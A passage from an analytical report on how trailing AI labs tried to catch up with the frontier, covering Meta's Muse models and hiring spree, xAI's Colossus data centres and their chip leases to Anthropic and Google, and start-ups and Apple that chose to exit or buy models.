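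The size of that commitment is hard to reconcile with the discouragement prediction, because Meta's best released model was still Llama 4. But Zuckerberg was excited about the progress his researchers were reporting, so he may have thought Meta was much closer to the frontier than it looked. Meta would also have spent some of the money on data centres for advertising and recommendations however Llama 4 had turned out.

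### Pay offers, departures and layoffs

The pay figures from 2025 are much less certain than the price of the Scale deal. Meta didn't publish any researcher's contract, so most of the numbers come from competitors or anonymous sources in the press.

Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was exaggerating. He said that only a few people in senior roles could get offers of that size, and the money was not simply a signing bonus. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta, denied that the three had received $100 million bonuses. So very large packages existed, but there is no good evidence that they were typical.

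The *New York Times* reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, accepted an offer from Meta of about $250 million over four years. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, a package that could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called that description "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch turned the offer down, then joined Meta in October on terms neither side disclosed.

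Even the rumoured pay figures are small compared with the cost of data centres. If Meta gave 50 researchers $100 million each over four years, it would spend $1.25 billion a year, less than 2% of its 2025 capex. If one of those researchers made a $50 billion data centre 1% more productive, the improvement would be worth $500 million. A company that has already decided to buy the chips can therefore rationally pay salaries that would look absurd in an ordinary business.

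Some researchers left despite Meta's high pay. At least two of those it had hired from OpenAI went back within about a month, and LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to start his own company. Meta also cut roughly 600 jobs from Superintelligence Labs in October, but spared the small group, full of new recruits, that was building its next models. The cuts fit the advice in Wang's memo. Headcount is a poor measure of Meta's effort because the company was dismissing some AI staff and paying record sums for others in the same few months.

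### From open models to closed ones

Meta had let anyone download its Llama models, but it did not offer Muse Spark, the new lab's first model, for download. According to daily.dev, Meta presented this as temporary. In July 2026 Meta began charging developers for access to its models, and *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes its shift from an open alternative to OpenAI to a low-cost competitor.

In August, Meta still released a small model with open weights, Muse Glimmer, while selling access to its stronger models. Muse Glimmer scores 6 on the current index, below the median of 12 for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer*.

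In the race models, keeping an AI model closed makes it harder to copy and helps a lead last longer. This has little benefit for a lab whose model nobody wants to copy, so Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed makes more sense if it expected to be near the frontier, though it may simply have wanted the revenue.

### How testers scored Muse Spark

Meta released Muse Spark on April 8, 2026. It scored 52, behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Artificial Analysis wrote that it "essentially closes the gap" to the frontier. But the rise from Maverick's 18 exaggerates what the new team achieved. Muse Spark was a reasoning model, meaning it worked through a problem at length before answering, and Maverick was not. Other labs had released reasoning models well before Llama 4, so part of the gain came from adopting a method that was already common.

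Meta's own scores for Muse Spark were higher than the independent ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, Meta reported 50.2% in an extended thinking mode and 58% with several copies of the model working in parallel, according to The Decoder. Artificial Analysis measured 39.9%, against 44.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41.6% for GPT-5.4. Only Meta's figures put Muse Spark ahead of its rivals. Both sets of results can be right, because a model usually does better when it uses more computing power on each question.

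Muse Spark was weakest at agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. On GDPval-AA, a test of realistic office tasks, it scored 1427, well behind GPT-5.4 (1676) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (1648), though ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro (1320). It also trailed all three on a hard test of computer terminal work. *Life After Llama* also found that it fell short in coding and agentic work. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, Muse Spark scored 42.5, while its main rivals scored about 76. It did lead on one difficult set of health questions.

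This was a serious weakness because agents were becoming the main commercial use of these models. Meta released three updates over the next five months. The first, Muse Spark 1.1, came out on July 9, and Meta claimed that it beat Google's latest Gemini at coding and reasoning (Weiss, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, 2026). Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 51, nine points below the leader, and found that it still lagged on agentic office work (*Muse Spark 1.1*, 2026). A week later, the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 57.

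By September the independent results were much closer to Meta's claims. Wang called Muse Spark 1.3 "very competitive with frontier models" in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) gave the public version a score of 61, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and gave a version available only to Meta's partners 62. The partners' version ranked first on a test of banking customer service, a kind of agentic work. The public version was also the cheapest model at its level, at $0.55 per task compared with $0.95 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

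### The Muse agent and Muse Wonder

On September 8, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can shop and organise things for its users. Witman reports that it became the most popular free app on Apple's App Store, with more than 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks. Muse Wonder became a product only five weeks after the launch, so Meta attracted these users before it had what it called a frontier model.

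Meta released Muse Wonder on October 12 in two versions. Developers could buy access to the standard version, but only subscribers to Meta's coding product could use the stronger one, Muse Wonder Full. Meta compared both with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Muse Wonder Full scored 56, two points below Opus 5.5, which supported the comparison.

That support lasted two weeks, until Artificial Analysis revised its index on October 27. No model from outside Anthropic and OpenAI scored above 50 on the revised index, so Muse Wonder Full must have scored 50 or lower. It still led one of the nine tests, which involves answering questions about complex documents.

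| Date in 2026 | Meta's model | Meta's score | Best rival's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 10 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | 60 | 9 |
| August 5 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | 61 | 7 |
| September 2 | Muse Spark 1.3 (partners only) | 62 | 66 | 4 |
| October 12 | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 58 | 2 |
| October 27, revised index | Muse Wonder Full | 50 at most | 58 | At least 8 |
| Mid-November, revised index | Muse Wonder | 44 | At least 62 | At least 18 |

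The August scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026). Scores from different rows aren't comparable because the firm also changed its tests between some of the earlier dates. The gaps are more informative, although a point may not mean the same thing on each version of the tests. The last row uses the weaker version of Muse Wonder.

The gap may have widened suddenly because Meta had tuned its models to familiar tests, since tests with private questions or answers carry 60% of the weight in the revised index. But the revision also added demanding coding and science tests, on which Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were strongest, and Muse Wonder Full may just be worse at those subjects. Google's Argon also fell, from 53 to 50, and Muse Spark 1.3 lost fewer points than the Chinese model GLM-5.3, which fell from 60 to 32.

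Meta had tried to answer the suspicion in advance. In its launch post, it plotted its models' scores on tasks like those it had trained for against their scores on unfamiliar tasks. Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than the trend for Muse Spark 1.3 predicted, which Meta attributed to a larger and stronger base model. This is a sensible test, but Meta chose the tasks and compared the model only with one of its own. The revised index was a similar test with tasks that Meta hadn't chosen, and the comparison with rivals was much less favourable.

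Muse Wonder was also expensive. It cost $6.95 per task on the revised index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). GPT-6 Astra cost $6.24 and scored 13 points higher.

### How long the catch-up took

Meta's return to the frontier could be dated to Muse Spark, 12 months after Llama 4, to Muse Spark 1.3, after 17 months, or to Muse Wonder, after 18. Artificial Analysis called Muse Spark "frontier-class" in April and announced in September that Meta had reached the frontier. Meta did not use the word "frontier" for any of the new lab's models until October.

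Comparing Meta's models with older rivals roughly indicates how far it lagged. In July, Muse Spark 1.1 tied GPT-5.4, which had been on sale since before April 8, so Meta was at least three months behind. In September, Muse Spark 1.3 tied Claude Fable 5, which was already the leader on July 10, so Meta was at least seven weeks behind.

By mid-November the frontier had advanced again. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 and still trailed Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Muse Wonder scored 44, two points behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Even if Muse Wonder Full scored the maximum of 50, it would be at least 12 points behind the leader. These gaps can't be converted into months using Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, because that rate is for a different index.

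At the start of December 2026, Meta trailed the leading labs on the broadest independent measure, though it remained competitive at some kinds of office work. It arguably came closest to the frontier in October, but it didn't stay that close.

### What the money bought

The clearest gain was in methods. Meta said Muse Spark matched Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute, after nine months of changes to the model's design, training and data selection. The comparison was with Meta's own year-old model, so some of the gain probably came from catching up with techniques that other labs already used. Independent tests support the claim that Muse Spark was efficient. It generated 58 million tokens to complete the April index, compared with 120 million for GPT-5.4 and 157 million for Claude Opus 4.6.

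Compute mattered more for Muse Wonder. Meta trained it at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power, and used a larger base model than before. Zuckerberg says a data centre of that size costs $50 billion to $60 billion to build and about $15 billion a year to run. On the revised index, Muse Wonder scores seven points more than Muse Spark 1.3, which scores 37 according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3*. Muse Wonder Full's advantage is at most 13 points. Meta's methods presumably improved between the two releases as well, so the extra compute can't explain the whole difference. The whole cost of Prometheus shouldn't be assigned to one model either, since Meta can use the data centre for later models or, if its plans for a cloud business work out, rent some of it to other companies.

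Muse Ember, a small model that Meta released in November, suggests that better methods can achieve a lot. It scores 36, one point below Muse Spark 1.3, and costs $0.14 per task. But labs often train small models on the answers of larger ones, so Muse Ember's low price may depend partly on the compute Meta used for Muse Wonder.

The new staff's contribution is the hardest to isolate, because they developed the methods and decided how to use the compute. The memo's advice and the timing make it plausible that they mattered a lot. Researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would also have known which approaches had worked or failed there. In the 2005 model of Aghion and colleagues, a laggard copies the leader for free and so spends less. Meta had to pay for much of this knowledge through salaries and the Scale deal, which is one reason learning from rivals could raise its budget.

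Other labs were catching up at the same time without hiring on Meta's scale. Between early June and mid-July 2026, the number of labs with a model scoring above 50 rose from two to six, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Moonshot, which has far fewer resources than Meta, was ahead of it in July and again in November. Meta may have needed to spend as much as it did to recover, given its existing teams and failed model, but a lab could get that close to the frontier for less.

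## xAI and the Colossus data centres, 2023 to 2026

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, the same month that OpenAI released GPT-4, so the company was behind from the start. Google and Meta had large businesses and years of AI research to draw on, but xAI had neither. A firm in this position never starts in the first race that Fudenberg and colleagues describe.

In the race models, every firm has the same abilities, but Musk was betting that xAI could build faster than its rivals. The company trained Grok 2 on chips rented from Oracle. In July 2024 Musk wrote that xAI would build its next, much larger system itself because being faster than any other AI company was "the only way to catch up".

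### Four months to build a supercomputer

Musk later said that data centre companies had quoted him 18 to 24 months for a cluster of 100,000 chips. xAI didn't have time to put up a building, so it took over a disused Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee. According to Musk, the factory had an electricity supply of about 15 megawatts and the cluster needed about 150. xAI made up most of the difference with rented gas turbines parked along one side of the building, and it put rented cooling units on the other side. Musk said the cooling units came to about a quarter of the mobile cooling capacity in the United States.

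The chips also caused rapid swings in the cluster's demand for power. During training, tens of thousands of chips pause and restart together, so demand can drop by half and recover within a fraction of a second. Generators can't adjust that quickly, so xAI installed Megapacks, the large batteries Tesla makes for power grids, to absorb the swings.

In September 2024 Musk announced that the cluster, which xAI calls Colossus, was running after 122 days. It held 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the standard for AI training, though outside analysts doubted that the site initially had enough power to run them all at once. xAI says it took another 92 days to double the number of chips to 200,000.

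Building a data centre in four months instead of 18 to 24 saves at least 14 months. That is longer than the nine months between GPT-4 and Google's first Gemini model, so fast construction could in principle make up for a very late start, but only if the lab's main shortage is chips.

xAI repeated the approach with Colossus 2, next to another existing building in Memphis. Workers began clearing land in February 2025, and the first 110,000 chips were in place by October, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, which draws on satellite images and company filings. The table measures compute in H100-equivalents, because newer chips do the work of several H100s.

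| Date | H100-equivalents | Power for computing | Estimated cost to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 278,000 | 239 MW | $9.1 billion |
| April 2026 | 556,000 | 490 MW | $18.6 billion |
| June 2026 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |
| February 2027 (projected) | 1,824,000 | 1,531 MW | $58.0 billion |

By June 2026, Colossus 2 alone had about eleven times the compute of the original cluster. Musk considered this expansion the easy part. Fortune (2026) reported that he compared his engineers' move into data centres to the "New York Yankees going in and playing a Little League team".

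### The dispute over the turbines

xAI gained much of its speed by not waiting for a grid connection, and people living nearby objected to the exhaust. Gas turbines give off nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. The factory is near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood in south-west Memphis that already had several industrial polluters.

In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, published aerial images showing 35 turbines at the site. xAI had applied for a permit for 15 and had not yet received it. The charity argued that a power plant of that size needs an air permit before it starts running. In June it gave notice that it would sue xAI on behalf of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation.

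xAI said it was complying with the law. It relied on an exemption for temporary equipment that stays in one place for less than a year, and the county health department agreed that the portable turbines didn't need a permit. In July the department approved 15 turbines, which xAI promised to fit with equipment that cuts emissions. The city of Memphis also tested the air that June and reported no dangerous levels of the pollutants it measured. The law center objected that the city hadn't measured ozone, the main ingredient of smog.

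In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency said in a new rule that large turbines of this kind need permits even if they are temporary, which supported the opponents' view. By then xAI had placed turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state line in Mississippi, "possibly to secure faster approval", according to Epoch AI. The NAACP objected to those too.

Part of xAI's advantage in construction speed therefore came from running turbines before regulators had reviewed them. A competitor with equally good engineers would have been slower if it had waited for a permit.

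### What Grok achieved

At first Colossus seemed to do what Musk wanted. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and an early version took first place on LMArena. Grok 4 followed in July and scored 73 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time, three points above the best models from OpenAI and Google. xAI had arguably reached the frontier in less than two and a half years. About four weeks after Grok 4's release, OpenAI released GPT-5 and narrowly took the lead.

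By early 2026 xAI was clearly behind again, especially at coding. Musk admitted at a conference that Grok trailed Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in this area, and said xAI aimed to catch up by mid-year, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"*. In the March post quoted in that title, he announced that he was rebuilding the company "from the foundations up". Only two of his co-founders were still there. He had ordered such a rebuild at least once before, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again*.

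Some of Musk's own employees had doubts about Grok. Some SpaceX engineers were slow to adopt it for technical work, and some xAI staff used Anthropic's Claude for coding, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026).

xAI's research teams were also shrinking. By mid-May 2026, fewer than five people worked on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a model, compared with more than 20 a year earlier, according to Huxiu's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议* (2026). The Chinese outlet also reports that Grok's coding project had at least four leaders within months and that someone accidentally deleted important training data.

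Huxiu describes a months-long project to train xAI's coding model on Claude's answers. After Anthropic cut off access, xAI's engineers reportedly continued through personal accounts and an intermediary. If this is accurate, one of the best-equipped labs was copying from a competitor that was running short of chips. Copying should have let xAI spend less, as in the 2005 model, but its spending on chips kept rising. That makes more sense if xAI lacked good training methods and people who knew how to use them, which it could not get by building data centres faster.

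The recovery in August, when Grok 4.6 came within two points of the leader, followed changes in staff as well as more compute. xAI had hired two senior executives from Cursor, the coding start-up, and SpaceX was buying the rest of the company. But that month Musk told Cursor's staff that Grok wasn't the leader in its market and badly needed to catch up, according to Gizmodo, citing a report by The Information.

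He had good reason to be cautious. Grok 4.7 did well at office work in October, but it presumably trailed the leader by at least eight points on the revised Artificial Analysis index, as Muse Wonder Full did.

Grok's popularity is harder to judge. In January 2026 xAI said its products reached about 600 million people a month, but that figure combined the Grok apps with X (formerly Twitter), which xAI had bought in 2025. Many of those people may never have used Grok, and even the combined figure was well below the Gemini app's in May.

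### Leasing the chips to Anthropic and Google

SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI in February 2026. According to Electrek's *Musk admits xAI ‘not built right’* (2026), the deal valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion and came just days after Tesla disclosed a $2 billion investment in xAI. xAI no longer had to raise money as a separate start-up, and SpaceX told investors in its June share sale that it would use some of the proceeds to expand its AI data centres.

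In May, Anthropic announced that it would use all the compute at the original Colossus, which by then had more than 220,000 chips. Its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, and it didn't have enough capacity to serve its customers. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that Anthropic's main services had recently been available about 99.1% of the time, which would mean almost 80 hours of downtime a year. Anthropic had also limited how much subscribers could use Claude at busy times.

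xAI could spare the chips partly because it had struggled to use them. SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres, because of delays in communication and mismatched chips, according to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, citing Bloomberg. Huxiu adds that xAI had installed several generations of chips there, which made it hard to train Grok, and that it moved the work to Colossus 2 and left a lot of capacity idle. In a large training run, chips have to wait for each other at every step, so slower ones hold back the rest. This matters less for answering customers' questions, since a company can run separate copies of a model on separate groups of chips. xAI's haste had therefore probably left it with a cluster that was more useful to a lab with too many customers than to one trying to train a better model.

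The lease soon grew beyond Colossus 1. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms in SpaceX's June prospectus with those Anthropic filed in October. SpaceX disclosed Google's terms in a filing on June 5, a week before its shares began trading.

| Lease | Chips | Monthly payment at full capacity | Planned end | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June terms | About 325,000 | $1.25 billion | May 2029 | About November 2026 |
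| Anthropic, October terms | Not disclosed | About $3.1 billion | During 2029 | April and May 2027, under two agreements |
| Google | About 110,000 | $920 million | June 2029 | About the end of March 2027 |

Either side can end any of these agreements with 90 days' notice after an initial period, which for Google runs to December 31, 2026, according to Particle News. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, explains that Google could also leave early, or take fewer chips for less money, if SpaceX missed a September 30 delivery deadline by more than a month. Google described the lease as bridge capacity to meet demand for its business AI service, according to The Next Web.

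The right to leave early makes the headline totals much less certain than they look. Anthropic's leases could be worth up to $120.5 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). But if full payments begin in December and Anthropic leaves as soon as it can, it would pay less than $19 billion from that month on. Google's payments over 33 months would total about $30 billion, but only the first six months, or about $5.5 billion, would be hard to get out of paying.

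### A failed catch-up or a successful data centre business?

In November 2026 Musk reportedly renamed his AI engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). Kitson (2026), in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate*, finds it paradoxical that Musk's AI business earns enormous sums by selling compute to the companies it wants to beat. On this view, xAI built Colossus to win the AI race, failed, and was saved by its rivals' demand for the chips.

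SpaceX described the leases very differently when it was preparing to sell shares. It called renting out compute while training its own models a "dual monetization strategy" and said it had enough capacity for both, according to askhoma's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. In the part of the filing that Willison (2026) quotes, SpaceX said Grok 5 was in training at Colossus 2 in May.

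A company about to go public has a motive to present idle chips as a strategy. The software developer Martin Alderson concludes that this motive, a real shortage of compute and a real advantage in building data centres all probably played a part (Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*; a REIT is a company that owns property and rents it out).

The rents suggest that the shortage was severe. Epoch AI's estimates imply that every 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 cost $9 billion to $10 billion. If Google is renting chips like these, its payments would match that cost in about ten months, excluding electricity, staff and other running costs. In the earlier example of resale value, a $10 billion data centre was worth $6 billion to a lab that lost the race. In 2026 a lab could apparently get back more than it had paid by renting out its chips, as long as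 its customers stayed for a year.

Google and Anthropic might not stay that long at these prices. Google pays about $11.50 per chip per hour, at the high end of public market prices, according to robonomics in *SpaceX*. Anthropic paid less than half as much per chip under the June terms, though many of its chips were older. SpaceX told US regulators that the shortage would let it easily find other customers if Anthropic left, but the shortage may ease. Anthropic has begun arranging its own data centres, and Forlini reports that these will take a growing share of its compute spending.

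SpaceX also depends heavily on one customer. Its AI revenue was $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). An unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid it about $5 billion that quarter.

The resale value probably doesn't explain why xAI built Colossus. In 2024 Musk presented it as a way to catch up, and there is no sign that he planned to rent it to a competitor. Even in May 2026 he said that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for a short lease, and Huxiu reports that he might take the chips back. He seems to have changed his mind by October, when SpaceX agreed to provide far more capacity and to wait until 2027 before giving notice.

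The timing is also a reason not to call the whole effort a failure. Grok 4.6 nearly reached the frontier in August 2026, three months after xAI gave up Colossus 1. So the leases didn't stop xAI from catching up, at least briefly, and the chips it gave up can't have been essential. But xAI soon fell back both times it got close to the frontier, in mid-2025 and in August 2026, and its data centres have so far been a much better investment than its models.

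That makes xAI's capex a poor measure of its effort to catch up. Even a company that had given up on the frontier would build data centres when competitors will pay more for chips than they cost. The number of chips xAI keeps for its own models is a better measure. Under the June terms, Anthropic's lease covered roughly 105,000 chips at Colossus 2. If Google's chips are also there, about half of the site's 440,000 were left for Grok and Cursor. Because these are newer chips, that half had the computing power of more than 500,000 H100s, over twice what xAI had when it trained Grok 4. Up to that point, xAI was still putting more compute into catching up.

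The October terms may have reversed this. They raised Anthropic's monthly payment by about $1.85 billion, which at the price Google pays would rent some 220,000 more chips, or nearly all that remained at Colossus 2. The number would be higher if Anthropic pays less per chip than Google, and lower if it pays extra for faster chips. SpaceX is adding a third building, which Epoch AI expects it to finish in February 2027. Until then, xAI may have less compute for its own models than it had in the summer, even though its parent is spending more on data centres than ever.

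## Trailing labs that stopped, sold or bought from rivals

Google, Meta and xAI are an unrepresentative sample of trailing labs, so studying only them would make any trait they share look like a cause of their spending. For example, all three could raise enormous sums, but money can't be the whole explanation if another rich company fell behind without joining the spending race.

### Start-ups that left the race

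Inflection AI, founded in March 2022, had raised $1.525 billion and spent a good part of it on a chatbot called Pi, according to OODA Loop (2024). In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its three founders and about 70 other staff. Microsoft also paid for a licence to Inflection's technology and a promise not to sue over the hiring. MSPoweruser's *UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds* puts the deal at $650 million. According to Fortune (2024), Microsoft said it had to pay to make Inflection's investors whole and prevent lawsuits, though $650 million is less than half of what Inflection had raised.

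Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), investigated the deal and found that Inflection's chatbot, Pi, was about as intelligent and accurate as many of its competitors. Inflection's problem was finding customers. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) reports that Pi had a very small share of British visits to chatbots and that Inflection hadn't managed to increase or sustain its user numbers. One party, whose name the CMA removed from the published decision, also said it was difficult to get Pi to the standard it needed to keep competing with the leading models.

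Inflection AI said in *The new Inflection* (2024) that it would now make custom models for businesses. Two months later, its new chief executive, Sean White, still ranked its model among the five most competent (White, *Redefining the Future of AI*, 2024). By November he had told TechCrunch that Inflection was no longer trying to compete on the next generation of models.

Adept, which built agents that operate a computer for office workers, raised $350 million in March 2023 at a valuation of at least $1 billion, according to PYMNTS. In June 2024 Amazon hired its chief executive, David Luan, and four other founders. *Amazon Onboards Adept* reports that two thirds of Adept's staff moved to Amazon. Amazon also licensed Adept's models, its agent technology and some of its data, according to the internal memo in Maginative's *Amazon Hires Adept AI Founders, Licenses Their Tech*.

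Adept gave its reason in a blog post quoted by GeekWire, writing that building both general intelligence and a product "would've required spending significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models". The remaining staff kept making agents with the models they already had.

Character.AI had raised about $190 million by August 2024, when Google rehired its founder Noam Shazeer. Character.AI said many more pretrained models had become available since it started, so it would use other developers' models alongside its own. Dominic Perella, its interim chief executive, told the *Financial Times* that October that training frontier models had become "insanely expensive". The company kept its app and focused on adapting models for it.

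In China, Kai-Fu Lee's start-up 01.AI was valued at more than $1 billion within its first year. Chinese media reported that it raised several hundred million dollars in a 2024 funding round. That October, its Yi-Lightning model came sixth in LMArena's ranking by users' votes, and Lee denied reports that the company had given up pretraining. Three months later, he told the Chinese outlet LatePost that 01.AI would stop training very large models because only big companies could afford to. Much of its training team reportedly moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba. The company then sold business software built on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor that gave its models away. Baichuan, another well-funded Chinese start-up, narrowed its work to medicine.

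All four companies blamed the cost of training or said that someone else could do it better. These statements deserve some suspicion, because a founder explaining an exit would rather blame the price of chips than a lack of customers. An outside body examined internal documents from only one of the four, Inflection, and found that it had both problems, expensive chips and too few customers.

Cost didn't force out every small lab. Moonshot, which belonged to the same group of Chinese start-ups as 01.AI and Baichuan, kept training large models and was ahead of Meta in July 2026.

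### Why a good offer can end a race early

In the race models, a firm that quits gets nothing. But the founders and many of the staff of Inflection, Adept and Character.AI got jobs at much richer companies, and their investors got some money back. Deals like these can make quitting the better choice. Suppose a start-up could spend another $1 billion for a 10% chance of building a business worth $12 billion. Its expected profit is $200 million, so it should continue if it would get nothing for quitting. If a large company offers $650 million for the team and a licence, the start-up's investors should accept.

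Resale value can therefore encourage a company either to spend or to stop. A company is more willing to buy chips if it can rent them out after a failure, but a high offer for its researchers today is a reason to stop before it fails. That offer may not last, because researchers can leave and models go out of date within months.

These exits also didn't remove much research from the industry. Inflection gave up, but most of its researchers carried on at Microsoft with a bigger budget. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had in substance acquired Inflection's ability to develop models and chatbots, and that the team could continue its plans there. Microsoft had said it wasn't interested in Pi's users or in owning a second chatbot.

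### Apple's deal with Google

Start-ups can run out of money, so their exits are weak evidence of what a rich company would do. Apple is the key case because it had plenty of money, was clearly behind, and chose to buy from rivals. In June 2025 it published evaluations in which its own server model did worse than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released 13 months earlier. It had also postponed a more personal version of Siri that it had advertised.

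On January 12, 2026, Apple and Google announced in a joint statement a multi-year agreement to base Apple's next generation of models on Gemini models and Google's cloud technology (Google, 2026). Apple said it had chosen Google's technology because it was "the most capable foundation" for those models. Apple's AI features would still run on its devices and its own private cloud system.

Neither Apple nor Google disclosed the price of their deal. Earlier reports had put it at around $1 billion, according to TechBriefly (2026), and Bloomberg had described that as a yearly fee. The deal isn't exclusive, and Apple tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before choosing Google, so it can switch suppliers if Google falls behind. A company that ties its products to its own models loses that option.

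Apple announced the new assistant, Siri AI, in June. *Apple bets on AI again* (AFP, in Gulf News, 2026) described this as outsourcing key iPhone features to Google. A test version reached American users in September. In November, John Ternus, who had just succeeded Tim Cook as chief executive, said the assistant mostly acts only when asked, according to *Apple's AI research lifts its quarterly costs by up to 13%* (Rijo, 2026). Ternus said Siri gets 2.5 billion requests a day, but that figure covers all of Siri, and Apple hasn't said how many people use the new version.

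Apple's capex fell while its rivals' rose. It was $12.72 billion in the year to September 2025 and $9 billion the following year, less than 2% of revenue, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple’s capital-light AI strategy propels free cash flow to $136.1 billion* (2026). Alphabet spent more than five times that $9 billion in one quarter.

Apple could have afforded much more. Its $136.1 billion of free cash flow, the money left from its operations after capex, is slightly more than the low end of Meta's capex forecast for 2026. Apple spent much of it on share buybacks, which came to $62 billion in the nine months to June 2026. It still had about $147 billion in cash and securities at the end of that period, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026).

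Apple kept investing in AI, however. Its research and development spending rose 32% to $45.8 billion, an increase of about $11 billion, or eleven times the reported Gemini fee. In its filing for the first nine months, Apple attributed the rise mainly to infrastructure, including AI, and to staff costs. It expected operating expenses in the last quarter of 2026 to be 11% to 13% higher than a year earlier, and its chief financial officer again cited AI research. Apple also pays for some computing as a service, which can appear under research instead of capex. It trained its 2024 models on Google's chips, for example. By the definition of escalation used for Meta, Apple arguably escalated too, but on a far smaller scale and without trying to build its own frontier model.

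Apple also designs its own chips and new devices, so the share of the $11 billion that went to AI is unknown. The fall in capex is just as hard to interpret, because Apple never owned data centres on the scale of Google's or Meta's and so had less to cut.

Buying makes the most sense for a company whose customers don't care who trained the model. Apple still gets paid for an iPhone if its owner uses ChatGPT or Gemini on it. iPhone sales grew 22% in those nine months, before the new Siri was available.

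The models of research races leave out licensing, but we can add it to the 2005 model of Aghion and colleagues. A licence is the reverse of the losing penalty, because it lets the laggard earn something while it is behind. Suppose a leader earns 1 and a level firm earns 0.25. Without a licence, the laggard earns nothing and spends 0.21 on research. If a licence lets it earn 0.25, the same as a level firm, then L = −0.25 in the earlier formula. Its effort falls from 0.65 to 0.51, and its spending falls to 0.13. It still does some research because catching up would give it a chance to take the lead.

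Apple's decision therefore fits the discouragement prediction, but it doesn't show that Apple bought a model because it was far behind. Apple might have bought one even if its own had been only three months behind, because $1 billion a year is far less than the $50 billion or more that Zuckerberg says a one-gigawatt data centre costs to build.

### Microsoft and Amazon did both

Microsoft and Amazon each backed a leading lab and also built their own models. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and used the lab's models throughout its own products. When Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced the Inflection hires, he told employees that the company would keep building on OpenAI's models (Nadella (2024), in *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*).

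Microsoft's own effort was small at first. In August 2025 it released MAI-1-preview, trained on about 15,000 H100 chips when xAI already had 200,000 at Colossus. The model entered LMArena's ranking in 13th place. Mustafa Suleyman, the Inflection founder then running Microsoft's AI division, said that the contract with OpenAI had restricted what Microsoft could build, so the small effort may not have been a sign of discouragement. The two companies changed the contract in October 2025, leaving Microsoft with about 27% of OpenAI. Within weeks Suleyman set up a team to pursue what he called superintelligence. Microsoft also began using Anthropic's models in its office software and agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

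Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024 and built data centres for it. In December 2024 it released its own family of models, Nova, and the researchers from Adept worked on agents. A year later it put its model and chip teams under one executive, Peter DeSantis. In February 2026 it also agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI.

Neither company had reached the frontier with its own models by late October 2026, when both were at least eight points behind the leader on the revised Artificial Analysis index.

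A stake in the leader should weaken a trailing company's motive to catch up, because the company gets part of the leader's profit. Microsoft and Amazon also earn money by renting computing power to the labs they backed, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their own models still discourage those labs from charging too much, and would be a fallback if a partnership ended. Neither use requires the best model, which may be why neither company spent as visibly on a single catch-up attempt as Meta did.

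Their total capex is no guide to this choice, because much of it pays for computing power that they rent to cloud customers.

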